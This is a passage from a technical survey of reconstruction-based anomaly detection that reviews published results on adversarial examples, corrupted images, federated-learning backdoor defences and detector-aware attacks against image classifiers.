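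- **Unconditional CNN.** This has the same layer, but the decoder receives all of it.

For each model, the threshold was the 95th percentile of the errors on clean validation images. Qin and colleagues then measured the undetected rate, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The results below are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer:

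| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Conditional CNN | Unconditional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 19% | 28% | 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| SVHN, PGD | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 94% | 90% | 95% |

Nearly all of these attacks fooled the classifier. The exception was PGD against the capsule network on Fashion-MNIST, which succeeded 87% of the time.

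The MNIST results fit the idea that a wrong label helps reveal a small perturbation. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and even the unconditional decoder, which doesn't use the label, was enough to detect every attack. Carlini–Wagner perturbations are much smaller. For these, giving the decoder only the predicted class's features reduced the undetected rate from 63% to 28%, and from 47% to 8% when the attack was aimed at a particular wrong class.

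The benefit was less consistent on the other datasets. When PGD targeted a particular class, the conditional CNN missed more attacks than the unconditional one, 28% compared with 19% on Fashion-MNIST and 90% compared with 86% on SVHN. The capsule network missed fewer than either, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 46% on SVHN. The label alone can't explain that advantage, because the conditional CNN had the label too.

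All three models failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the error measure, because squared pixel distance reflects visual similarity less well in colour images than in images of digits on a plain background.

Qin and colleagues also tested attacks made on a substitute network with the same architecture. All three detectors caught every successful PGD attack of this kind on MNIST. But many of the attacks failed to transfer. The untargeted ones fooled the capsule network 8.5% of the time and the conditional CNN 32.6%.

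### Blur, fog and low contrast

Images are damaged by accident more often than by attack. Qin and colleagues used Corrupted MNIST, in which digits are altered by changes such as blur, fog and stray lines but remain readable to people. For most of the 17 corruptions, fewer than 1% of the images were both misclassified and unflagged. The rate was higher for blur (4.1% to 6.4%) and rotation (1.6% to 3.4%).

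Reduced contrast was the large exception. It caused the conditional CNN to misclassify 72% of the digits, and the mistakes it failed to flag made up 32.6% of all digits. The unconditional CNN's unflagged mistakes made up 49.4%. Lower contrast can reduce the squared error while making the digits harder to classify. The capsule network misclassified 92% of these digits but flagged every mistake.

These undetected rates count a corrupted digit as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, whether or not the detector flags it. With Gaussian noise, the capsule network misclassified 12.1% of the digits and the detector flagged all of those, but the paper gives no false alarm rate for the other 87.9%. Its noise result therefore measures something different from what Kalaria and colleagues tested.

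### Patches and colour photographs

An adversarial patch is a visible block of pixels that an attacker could print and place in a scene. Because a patch leaves the rest of the picture alone and may change its own area completely, one might expect it to produce a large reconstruction error. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* tested this in 2020 with a CNN and two capsule networks, all of which gave their decoders only the predicted class's features. The patches covered 40% of each image, because smaller ones rarely fooled the classifiers. When the patch ignored the detector, these shares of patched images were flagged:

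| Dataset | CNN | Capsule network | Modified capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18% | 99% | 99% |
| SVHN | 25% | 84% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 55% | 40% |

On CIFAR-10, no detector flagged much more than half of the images, even though patches replaced two-fifths of each one. The patches fooled the CNN 31% of the time, and its detector missed 76% of those successful attacks. The detectors for the two capsule networks missed 48% and 65% of the successful attacks.

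The low MNIST figure for the CNN is odd, since simple digits are usually easy. The paper suggests that enlarging the small images to fit the network may have hurt detection. The weak detection mattered little in practice, because the patches fooled that network only about 0.3% of the time.

The detector probably misses some patched images in the colour datasets because reconstruction errors on normal images were larger and more varied for SVHN and CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. This may be because a decoder that receives only the features of one class also has to rebuild the background. A threshold that passes 95% of normal images then has to be high, and a patched image's error can stay below it.

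An experiment with a different kind of model supports this explanation. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN whose generator receives a class label. To check an image, they searched for the generator input that came closest to reproducing it under the predicted label, and used the remaining squared error as the score. They measured the area under the ROC curve only where the false positive rate is below 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02.

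On MNIST, reconstruction error under the predicted label scored between 0.152 and 0.161, well above the 0.089 to 0.100 of an unconditional GAN detector. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 0.018 and 0.025, about the same as guessing and worse than the unconditional detector's 0.056 to 0.058. The generator rebuilt even clean photographs badly, so a wrong label made little difference to the error.

The class label could still expose the attacks on photographs, but reconstruction error was a poor way of using it. When Wang and colleagues replaced that error with the discriminator's estimate of whether the image was real and belonged to the predicted class, the CIFAR-10 scores rose to between 0.182 and 0.190.

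### Unknown digits and unusual records

There is less evidence about how CVAEs themselves handle ordinary outliers, which nobody has altered to fool a classifier. A close relative, the conditional latent space VAE, places each class around its own centre in the latent space. Norlander and Sopasakis had no labelled anomalies when they introduced it in 2019, so they could not calculate an AUC. They instead used a measure that favours anomaly scores that enclose most of the data in a small region. This measure doesn't show whether the points outside that region are the ones a user would want to find.

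Åström and Sopasakis tested the later ensemble version on known normal classes and unknown outlier classes. On MNIST it had an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.957 for the second-best method. The methods it beat included an ordinary VAE, which is an unconditional baseline. But the new model also combined several networks, and Åström and Sopasakis report that it gained more from this than the other methods did. The difference of 0.017 therefore reflects both the class-specific priors and the ensemble.

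In tabular data, many columns besides a class label can serve as the condition. For example, a large data transfer may be routine for a user who runs backups but suspicious for a database administrator. In *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conditioned a model on one column and trained it to reconstruct the others. Their main model, a conditional Wasserstein autoencoder, resembles a CVAE, but its encoder maps each input to a single code rather than a distribution, and its training replaces the KL term with another measure of how far the codes are from the prior.

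The column was chosen automatically. For each candidate, the procedure trained a model for one epoch and measured how well it predicted held-out data that were mostly normal. It then kept the best column, or used none if that worked better. Over eight datasets, the mean AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.760 for the same architecture without a context:

| Dataset | No context | With the chosen context |
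|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | 0.678 | 0.895 |
| Census records | 0.676 | 0.743 |
| Contraceptive choice survey | 0.702 | 0.751 |
| Bank marketing | 0.654 | 0.687 |
| Network intrusions (KDD) | 0.674 | 0.639 |
| Spotify songs | 0.697 | 0.665 |

The other two datasets, both from cybersecurity, showed no change. For one of them, the procedure had chosen not to use a context. The paper is inconsistent about the KDD data. In a second table, the procedure chooses no context for KDD either, which removes the loss and raises the mean to 0.801.

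The solar flare dataset accounts for most of the average improvement. It has only 1,066 rows and 43 anomalies, and without it the mean gain over the remaining seven datasets falls from 0.037 to about 0.012. The contextual model also divided each error by the largest training error in the same context, while the baseline used raw errors. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from putting errors from different contexts on a common scale, which a user could do without conditioning the network.

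King and colleagues also tried an actual CVAE, adapted from one they credit to Pol's group. Its AUC was 6.21% higher on average than that of the version without a context. This figure is optimistic because they tried every column as the context and kept the one with the highest AUC, which requires labelled anomalies that a real user would not have. With 38 columns in the census data, for example, at least one is likely to help by chance.

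### Malicious clients in federated learning

A CVAE can check models as well as images. In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train copies of one model on their own data and return the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The data stay private, but a malicious client can return harmful weights. In a Byzantine attack, the attacker tries to ruin the shared model, and one harmful update can be enough. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to work normally except when an input contains a secret pattern.

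Honest clients can look anomalous too. If one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their updates will differ although neither is malicious. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, designed a defence for this situation. The server keeps 250 labelled images and checks each client's model as follows:

1. It runs the images through the model and records the activation maps, which are the outputs of the model's layers.
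2. It subtracts the geometric median of all the clients' maps, the point with the smallest total distance to them, and squeezes the results into the range from 0 to 1.
3. A CVAE rebuilds the adjusted maps, with each image's class label as the condition. The mean squared error is the client's score.
4. A clustering step decides which scores are too high, and the server averages only the remaining models.

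To train the CVAE, the server first trains its own copy of the shared model on the 250 images. It discards the activation maps from the first ten epochs, when they change erratically, and uses those from the next ten. Small errors in these maps could cause posterior collapse, so the weight of the KL term starts at zero and rises later.

The label in this system is always correct because the server uses its own images, whose contents are known. The CVAE uses the label only to determine which activations are normal for a given class, such as images of a 7. A harmful model is detected because its activations differ from the normal ones, so detection does not depend on a mismatched label.

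The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and half of the clients were drawn at random in each round. The four Byzantine attacks reversed the signs of the weights, added noise to them, replaced them all with one value or multiplied them by ten. In every attack scenario, FL-CLEANER blocked all of the attackers and no honest clients. With no attackers, it blocked fewer than 1% of clients.

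The backdoor results need more care. The success rate is the share of inputs with the secret pattern that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class:

| Dataset and attack | Success, no defence | Success, FL-CLEANER | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FL-CLEANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, distributed backdoor | 95.4% | 0.2% | 21.2% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 9.1% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 95.1% |
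| Fashion-MNIST, distributed backdoor | 6.1% | 0.2% | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 100% | 0.3% | 59.6% | 69.1% |

In two of the four cases the attack barely worked even without a defence, so only the other two are a serious test. FL-CLEANER did well in both, and Ben Ghali and colleagues call it the only effective defence that does not harm accuracy. Another defence, FLDetector, had higher accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (75.0% and 71.4%), but the backdoors still succeeded 16.3% and 43.9% of the time.

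The clustering step is partly responsible for this result. Earlier systems blocked every client whose error was above the average, which excludes about half of the clients even when none are malicious. FL-CLEANER sorts the errors and accepts clients from the lowest error upward until it reaches a gap larger than 30% of the distance between the lowest and highest errors.

Suppose six honest clients have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. Every gap is 0.1, which is below the limit of 0.15, so all six pass. A threshold at the average, 1.25, would block three of them. If two attackers join with errors of 6.0 and 6.2, the limit rises to 1.56, and the gap of 4.5 separates them from the rest. But a third attacker with an error of 2.5 would now pass, because the two extreme errors have raised the limit.

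FL-CLEANER's predecessor, FedCAM, also scored activation maps with a CVAE but did poorly when clients had different kinds of data. Ben Ghali and colleagues blame both its use of the average error as a threshold and its CVAE training. They changed both but did not test either change alone. Replacing the threshold with clustering must explain much of the drop in false alarms, since an average threshold blocks honest clients however good the CVAE is. But clustering can't find attackers unless the CVAE gives them clearly higher errors, so perfect detection required both parts.

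### What a fixed set of anomalies leaves out

None of the attacks in these experiments tried to lower the reconstruction error. The results therefore depend on which anomalies were chosen for the test, and could change a great deal with a different choice, as they did between the two versions of FGSM on CIFAR-10. Kalaria and colleagues, Qin and colleagues and the patch study all report separate tests in which the attacker targets the detector.

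The anomalies were also far more common than in most real systems, where even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms.

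## Why some anomalies are rebuilt accurately

An anomaly can have a low reconstruction error even if nobody designed it to. Training reduces the error on normal data but does not directly control how the network reconstructs other inputs. The network may therefore accurately rebuild anomalies that continue a pattern far beyond the training examples, fall between two groups of examples, or combine familiar parts in an arrangement that never occurs in normal data.

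### Far outside the data

Extrapolation is easiest to analyse in principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the $d$ directions along which the data vary most. Suppose the data are centred on zero and each input $x$ is a row of $n$ numbers. The $d$ directions form the columns of a matrix $V$, and because they are perpendicular and have length 1, $V^\top V = I$. The code of $x$ is $xV$, and its reconstruction is $xVV^\top$. Now take any list $c$ of $d$ numbers and let $a = cV^\top$. Then

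$$aVV^\top = c\,(V^\top V)\,V^\top = cV^\top = a,$$

so $a$ has a reconstruction error of exactly zero. The length of $a$ equals the length of $c$, which can be anything. If every training point lies within a distance $R$ of the origin and $c$ is longer than $R + \delta$, then $a$ is more than $\delta$ away from all of them, however large $\delta$ is.

Bouman and Heskes prove this in a similar way, building on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988, and extend it to linear autoencoders. At the optimum, the encoder has weights $VC$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder has weights $C^{-1}V^\top$. $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel, so the reconstruction is again $xVV^\top$.

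For example, suppose that in some group of people, weight in kilograms is roughly height in centimetres minus 100. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code could learn this line. It would then perfectly rebuild the data for a person who is four metres tall and weighs 300 kilograms.

Most modern networks are nonlinear, but many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. As one moves outward from the data, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and from there on the network is linear. Bouman and Heskes give a minimal example in which all normal points lie on the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. A single ReLU can encode these points if its bias keeps it switched on for all of them. The same weights also rebuild $(1000, 1000)$ without error.

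They found the same behaviour in small trained networks. One network encoded each point as a single number and was trained on 100 points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Its reconstruction error was lower in a region well outside the data than in much of the area the data occupied. Such regions need not extend forever, because a trained encoder and decoder may not match exactly far from the data.

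### Between clusters

Sigmoid units are less prone to this because their output levels off at both ends, so the decoder can't keep extending a line. When Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid autoencoder on a single cluster, its low-error region ended close to the outermost points. But with two clusters, a strip of low error appeared in the gap between them. Many points in the strip had a lower error than some normal points, though none had a lower error than all of them.

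Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, attribute this kind of failure to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. With a one-number code, everything the decoder can output lies on a curve. The curve has to reach both clusters, and because the decoder is continuous, it also produces points in the gap between them, where there are no training examples.

Bouman and Heskes looked for such failures in images by training convolutional autoencoders on a few MNIST digits. These models received no class label, and their codes had only two numbers, which made it possible to search the code space on a grid. At each grid point, they decoded the code into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder and measured the error:

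| Training digits | Error of the image found | Lowest error on any training image |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

(These are probably sums over pixels, since a mean could not exceed 1 for pixel values between 0 and 1.)

In the model trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, the image's code lay outside the region that the training digits occupied. The image shared some strokes with those digits but did not look like any of them. In the other model, the code lay where the two classes met, and the image mixed features of a 0 and a 1.

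The search method partly explains the size of the gap between the two columns. Each image it found was a decoder output, so it contained only detail that the decoder can produce, while a real digit also has detail that two numbers can't store. The experiment shows that an image can have a very low error without being a digit, but not how often naturally occurring anomalies would look like that.

Extrapolation is sometimes desirable. Bouman and Heskes found another area with low error and few training examples at the edge of the region for 1s. The images there were 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a useful detector should accept.

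The failures also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next. A user who has only normal data therefore can't tell from the training results whether a model is safe. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies that the model rebuilds accurately before relying on it as a detector, using gradient-based optimisation when the code has too many dimensions for a grid search.

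### Familiar parts in new arrangements

An autoencoder can also accurately rebuild anomalies that are neither far from the data nor blends of two examples. Yoon and colleagues trained an unconditional autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits. It rebuilt blank images and characters from other alphabets well, but it rebuilt a picture of a shirt badly, so it had not simply learned to copy its input.

Yoon and colleagues then made two kinds of false digit. Blanking out the top or bottom half of a real digit gave images that the autoencoder could hardly distinguish from whole ones, with an AUC of 0.523. Joining the top of one digit to the bottom of a digit from another class gave an AUC of 0.761. They suggest that the autoencoder learns to rebuild each part of an image separately and cannot check whether the parts form a valid whole. This would also explain why a digit left out of training can be hard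 to detect, since a 9, for instance, looks rather like a 4 laid over a 7.

Larger codes seem to make such recombination easier. When Yoon and colleagues left the 9s out of training and tried to detect them, the AUC was highest, at 0.825, with a code of eight numbers. It fell to 0.614 with 16 numbers and to 0.506 with 64. Smaller codes also did worse, with two numbers giving 0.626. A user without any 9s to test on would have had trouble finding the best size.

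Sometimes an autoencoder rebuilds anomalies accurately because its training data contained some. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on images of the digit 0 with 5% 2s mixed in. At first the error fell mainly for the 0s, because they were much more common. Once their errors were small, the 0s produced only small gradients, and the 2s began to dominate the updates. By the time training converged, after more than 4,000 passes through the data, the autoencoder rebuilt both digits about equally well. Stopping early kept the errors further apart, but the autoencoder had not yet learned to rebuild the 0s accurately.

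In a CVAE, mislabelled training images should have a similar effect. If some cats in the training set are labelled "dog", the model learns to rebuild cats under that label, even though it is supposed to flag that combination.

### High likelihoods for the wrong images

Replacing the reconstruction error with a likelihood doesn't solve the problem. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that several kinds of generative model give higher likelihoods to some images from other datasets than to their training images. Its main tests used Glow, a normalising flow, which is an invertible network that computes likelihoods exactly. The approximation error of a VAE's encoder therefore can't be the cause of this result.

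"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Glow trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits for new photographs from that dataset but only 2.389 for the house numbers of SVHN. An image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST needed 2.958 bits for clothing and 1.833 for MNIST digits. VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, also gave higher likelihoods to the images from the other dataset in both cases. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs higher likelihoods.

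Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, attribute the accurate reconstruction of anomalies to low-level features such as edges. They trained one hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent codes, on images of clothing and another on digits. When both models received the same images, their features were strongly correlated in early layers and less so in later layers. Features that describe the edge of a sleeve can apparently also describe a pen stroke. The clothing model rebuilt digits about as well as clothing, so its reconstruction error was no better than its likelihood for detecting anomalies.

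However, the higher layers still contained useful information. Havtorn and colleagues kept the higher codes and replaced the $k$ lowest ones with random draws from what the model expected, given the higher ones. The rebuilt digits then looked more like clothing. This led to a new score,

$$\text{score}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x) - \text{ELBO}_{>k}(x),$$

where $\text{ELBO}_{>k}$ is the bound computed with the $k$ lowest codes replaced. A high score means that the model could describe the input well only by using low-level detail that its higher codes did not predict.

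For digits given to the clothing model, the AUC rose from 0.268 with the ordinary ELBO to 0.984 with the best version of the new score. For house numbers given to a model of CIFAR-10, the new score had an AUC of 0.891. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues reported results for the $k$ with the highest AUC on each pair of datasets, and choosing $k$ this way requires examples of the anomalies. They also expect the score to fail when anomalies differ from normal data only in low-level detail.

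### What a class label changes

A class label should remove some blends. In the two-line model, the point $(1, 1)$ is halfway between $(2, 0)$ from class A and $(0, 2)$ from class B. The version that ignores the label and uses a two-number code rebuilds this point with a squared error of about 0.0008. The ideal CVAE has an error of about 1 under either label, because each label limits its output to one axis. But a label can't remove blends within a class. If some people write their 7s with a crossbar and others without, the decoder for 7s still has to cover both styles and may also cover the gap between them.

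A label by itself also does not stop extrapolation, though this is inferred from the mathematics and not from experiments on CVAEs. The ideal CVAE extends class A's line far beyond the data, as the example of $(10, 0)$ showed. At the threshold of 0.038 used earlier, it accepts points on that line up to nearly 20 units from the centre. Training a separate VAE for each class would not help, because each one could extrapolate from its own class in the same way.

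With photographs, even blends between classes can go undetected. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested class-conditional versions of Glow, in which each class has its own Gaussian in the latent space. They took pairs of correctly classified images from different classes and mixed them pixel by pixel in gradually changing proportions. They then checked whether the likelihood fell below a detection threshold anywhere along the way:

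| Dataset | Pairs tested | Blends that were never detected | Real test images that pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,487 | 0.5% of pairs | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,179 | 100% of pairs | 78.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs at either end. The threshold rejected about a fifth of real test photographs but none of the blends. (Both images in each pair had already passed it.)

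Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how well a class label predicts the pixels. The average 1 is a good guess for most pixels in an image of a 1, whereas the label "cat" leaves the animal's position, pose and background unknown. To test this explanation, they put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends now had high likelihoods, as they did for photographs. The failure can therefore occur even when the classes are easy to tell apart.

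Wrong labels were hard to detect too. Even models that classified well gave an image nearly the same likelihood under its true class and under the most probable wrong one. With ten classes, a model can assign 99.999% probability to the right class if the log-likelihoods differ by only about 14 (the paper gives 6, using base-10 logarithms). The log-likelihood of an image is in the thousands and varies by much more than 14 from one image to the next, so an image's likelihood doesn't reveal whether its label is wrong.

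In the two-line model, by contrast, the wrong label lowered the log-likelihood of $(1.5, 0.05)$ by more than 110. The bottleneck probably explains the difference. A flow has to preserve every detail of its input, so it can represent any image under any label, whereas the ideal CVAE cannot because its code is a single number. A CVAE with a large code might behave more like the flow, so the flow results are a reason for caution about such a model. They don't establish how a CVAE with a narrow code would do on the same blends.

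### Distances in latent space

If the decoder rebuilds an anomaly well by extrapolating, the anomaly's code is probably unusual, as with the point $(10, 0)$ in the two-line model. Several methods therefore also measure how far a code is from normal codes. Bouman and Heskes cite Denouden and colleagues (2018), who proposed using the Mahalanobis distance in latent space, and Cheng and colleagues (2021), who proposed using the distance from the centre of the normal codes.

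Beggel and colleagues tested the combination with an adversarial autoencoder, which uses a second network instead of a KL term to make the codes follow a chosen prior. They trained it on T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST and used pullovers as the anomalies. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies flagged and the share of normal images accepted. It was 0.72 using reconstruction error alone and 0.73 using the likelihood of the code under the prior. Flagging an image if either score looked abnormal raised it to 0.80, so each score must have caught some pullovers that the other missed.

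This remedy is less suited to blends, because their codes can lie between those of normal examples. The mixture of a 0 and a 1 that Bouman and Heskes found had such a code, and they doubt that distances or densities in latent space are reliable in general. Another weakness, according to Beggel and colleagues, is that anomalies that form a small cluster of their own can have more probable codes than normal examples near the edge of the distribution.

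### Memory modules

Another approach is to stop unusual codes from reaching the decoder. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, placed a memory between the encoder and decoder of an unconditional autoencoder. The memory is a list of $N$ learned codes $m_1, \dots, m_N$ that represent typical normal patterns. For an input with code $z$, the module works as follows:

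1. It measures the similarity between $z$ and each $m_i$ by the cosine of the angle between them.
2. It turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It sets small weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1 again.
4. It passes the weighted average $\hat{z} = \sum_i w_i m_i$ to the decoder in place of $z$.

Decoding a weighted average of stored codes addresses extrapolation, because an average with positive weights always lies within the codes' convex hull, the region they enclose. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a code ten times as long as a normal one, pointing in the same direction, retrieves the same average. The decoder then produces the same output for both inputs, so the more distant input should have a large reconstruction error.

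Blends are still possible, since an average of two stored codes may not resemble any normal example. Step 3 is meant to limit blending by allowing only a few codes to contribute. When Gong and colleagues trained the model on 5s and gave it a 9, it returned a 5 of a similar shape, whereas a plain autoencoder rebuilt the 9.

With each class in turn treated as normal, the memory raised the average AUC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10. Most of this gain came from the memory itself, since a version that did not limit how many codes contribute reached 0.973 and 0.606. The CIFAR-10 result was still not far above guessing. Bouman and Heskes also object that a memory makes the network harder to train and much worse at rebuilding normal inputs.

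*Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines a memory with a GAN. In this method, most normal codes lie inside the convex hull of the stored codes and anomalous ones lie outside it. This should make normal inputs easy to rebuild and anomalies hard to rebuild.

### Normalised autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues changed the training objective itself so that it penalises well-rebuilt anomalies. Their normalised autoencoder turns the reconstruction error $e(x)$ into a probability density:

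$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-e(x)/T)}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int \exp(-e(x)/T)\,dx$$

The constant $T$ determines how quickly the density falls as the error rises, and dividing by $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to 1. An anomaly with a low error now has a cost, because it takes up probability that could have gone to normal data. The gradient of the training loss shows how this works:

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\nabla e(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\nabla e(x')\right]\Big)$$

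Each update lowers the reconstruction error on training examples and raises it on samples $x'$ drawn from the model's own density. These samples come mostly from regions where the error is low, so any kind of anomaly that the autoencoder rebuilds well should eventually appear among them. Training will then raise the error on that kind of anomaly.

Yoon and colleagues compared three unconditional models with the same architecture, using reconstruction error as the score. The AUCs were:

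| Normal data | Anomalies | Autoencoder | VAE | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without 1s | 1s | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.919 |
| MNIST without 9s | 9s | 0.537 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| MNIST, average over all ten digits | The digit left out | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.963 |

The normalised autoencoder improved on the other models most where they did far worse than guessing. It also detected the false digits that the plain autoencoder had missed, with an AUC of 0.999 for half digits and 0.992 for joined ones.

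The method depends on finding well-rebuilt anomalies during training. Two standard sampling methods, which start their searches near training examples or from earlier samples, gave average AUCs of only 0.679 and 0.682 on the held-out digits, about the same as the plain autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues got their results by starting from images that the decoder can output, because errors tend to be low there. Restricting all latent codes to the surface of a sphere also helped in a shorter experiment with held-out 9s, where the AUC was 0.957 with the restriction and 0.662 without it.

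Yoon and colleagues also used some anomalies for tuning, choosing each model's settings by its performance on outside images (plain grey images for the MNIST tests and digits for the CIFAR-10 tests). Sampling slows training, and one pass through MNIST took about ten minutes on their graphics card, but checking a new image takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder. A class-conditional version would probably have to draw samples under every label, because the decoder may rebuild an anomaly badly as a 4 but well as a 9.

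## Attacks that keep the reconstruction error low

An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier and keeps the reconstruction error below the threshold. The search is possible because the error is differentiable. Backpropagation, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight during training, can also calculate how the error changes with each pixel when the weights are fixed. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten or darken so that the CVAE reconstructs the image more accurately. FGSM and PGD use the same kind of gradient to fool a classifier.

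In the two-line model, the point $(1.5, 0)$ has a squared error of 2.25 under label B. The derivative of the error is 3 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, so an attacker needs to reduce only the first coordinate. Moving the point to $(1.4, 0)$ lowers the error to 1.96, and further steps lower it more.

Turning the error into a p-value does not prevent this. The p-value has no useful gradient because it depends on a rank, which changes in jumps. But the attacker can reduce the error instead, since a lower error never gives a lower p-value.

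### Two aims in one objective

Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $t$ the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda\, e(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss for class $t$, which is small when the classifier confidently predicts $t$. The second term, $e$, is the reconstruction error under label $t$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The attack is detector-unaware when $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda = 1$, it only lowers $e$, and the classifier may still classify the image correctly.

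To evade the detector, an attacker must use one limited perturbation both to fool the classifier and to keep the reconstruction error low under the wrong label. A tiny change can be enough to fool the classifier, but lowering the error takes further changes, which may undo some of that effect. An attacker who must do both therefore fools the classifier less often, so a detector can stop some attacks without flagging them.

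Suppose that with a low weight $\lambda$ the attack fools the classifier on 95% of images, but only 5% of those pass the detector. With a medium $\lambda$ it fools the classifier on 70%, and half of those pass. With a high $\lambda$ it fools the classifier on 10%, and nearly all of those pass. The undetected rates, as shares of all images, are about 5%, 35% and 10%. The medium weight is the most dangerous, although the low weight fools the classifier more often and the high weight gets a larger share of its successful attacks past the detector. A fair test has to find the most effective weight and report the undetected rate at that weight.

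### The cost of evasion in the two-line model

With the threshold of 0.038, the two-line detector accepts any point within about 0.196 of the given label's line. To pass as a member of B, the class A point $(0.5, 0)$ has to move about 0.30, and the class A point $(1.5, 0)$ about 1.30. Evasion requires less movement where the classes lie close together. About 38% of class A lies within 0.5 of the vertical axis, and about 15% would pass as B without moving.

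These distances apply when the attacker supplies the label, for example by filing a record under the wrong class. If a classifier chooses the label, the attacker has to fool it too. The best possible classifier for these data picks whichever line is nearer, which gives the following minimum distances:

| Starting point | To fool the classifier | To pass the detector as B | To do both |
|---|---|---|---|
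| (0.5, 0) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.32 |

The detector adds almost nothing to the perturbation an attacker needs for the point near the overlap, and about a quarter for the other point. Real classifiers are much easier to fool than this ideal one, so a detector could account for anywhere from none to most of the perturbation, depending on how good it is. When the model ignores the label, $(1.5, 0)$ has the same tiny error under B as under A, so the attacker only has to fool the classifier.

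### Capsule networks and CNNs

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) introduced the capsule detector and an attack that takes the detector's reconstruction error into account. The attack got past the detector but changed the classifier's answer much less often than an ordinary attack did.

Qin and colleagues ran a fuller version of this test in 2019 on their three models, none of which is a CVAE. They chose the weight between the two aims separately for each model and dataset, to make the attack as strong as possible. A targeted attack counts as a success only if the classifier gives the particular wrong answer that the attacker wanted. The undetected rates were:

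| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Conditional CNN | Unconditional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 33.7% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, targeted | 79.2% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| SVHN, untargeted | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

(The table omits targeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST because the paper gives two different results for the conditional CNN.)

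On MNIST, all three models had an undetected rate of 0% when the attack did not take the detector into account. When the same attack did, between a third and nearly nine-tenths of all attempts succeeded undetected.

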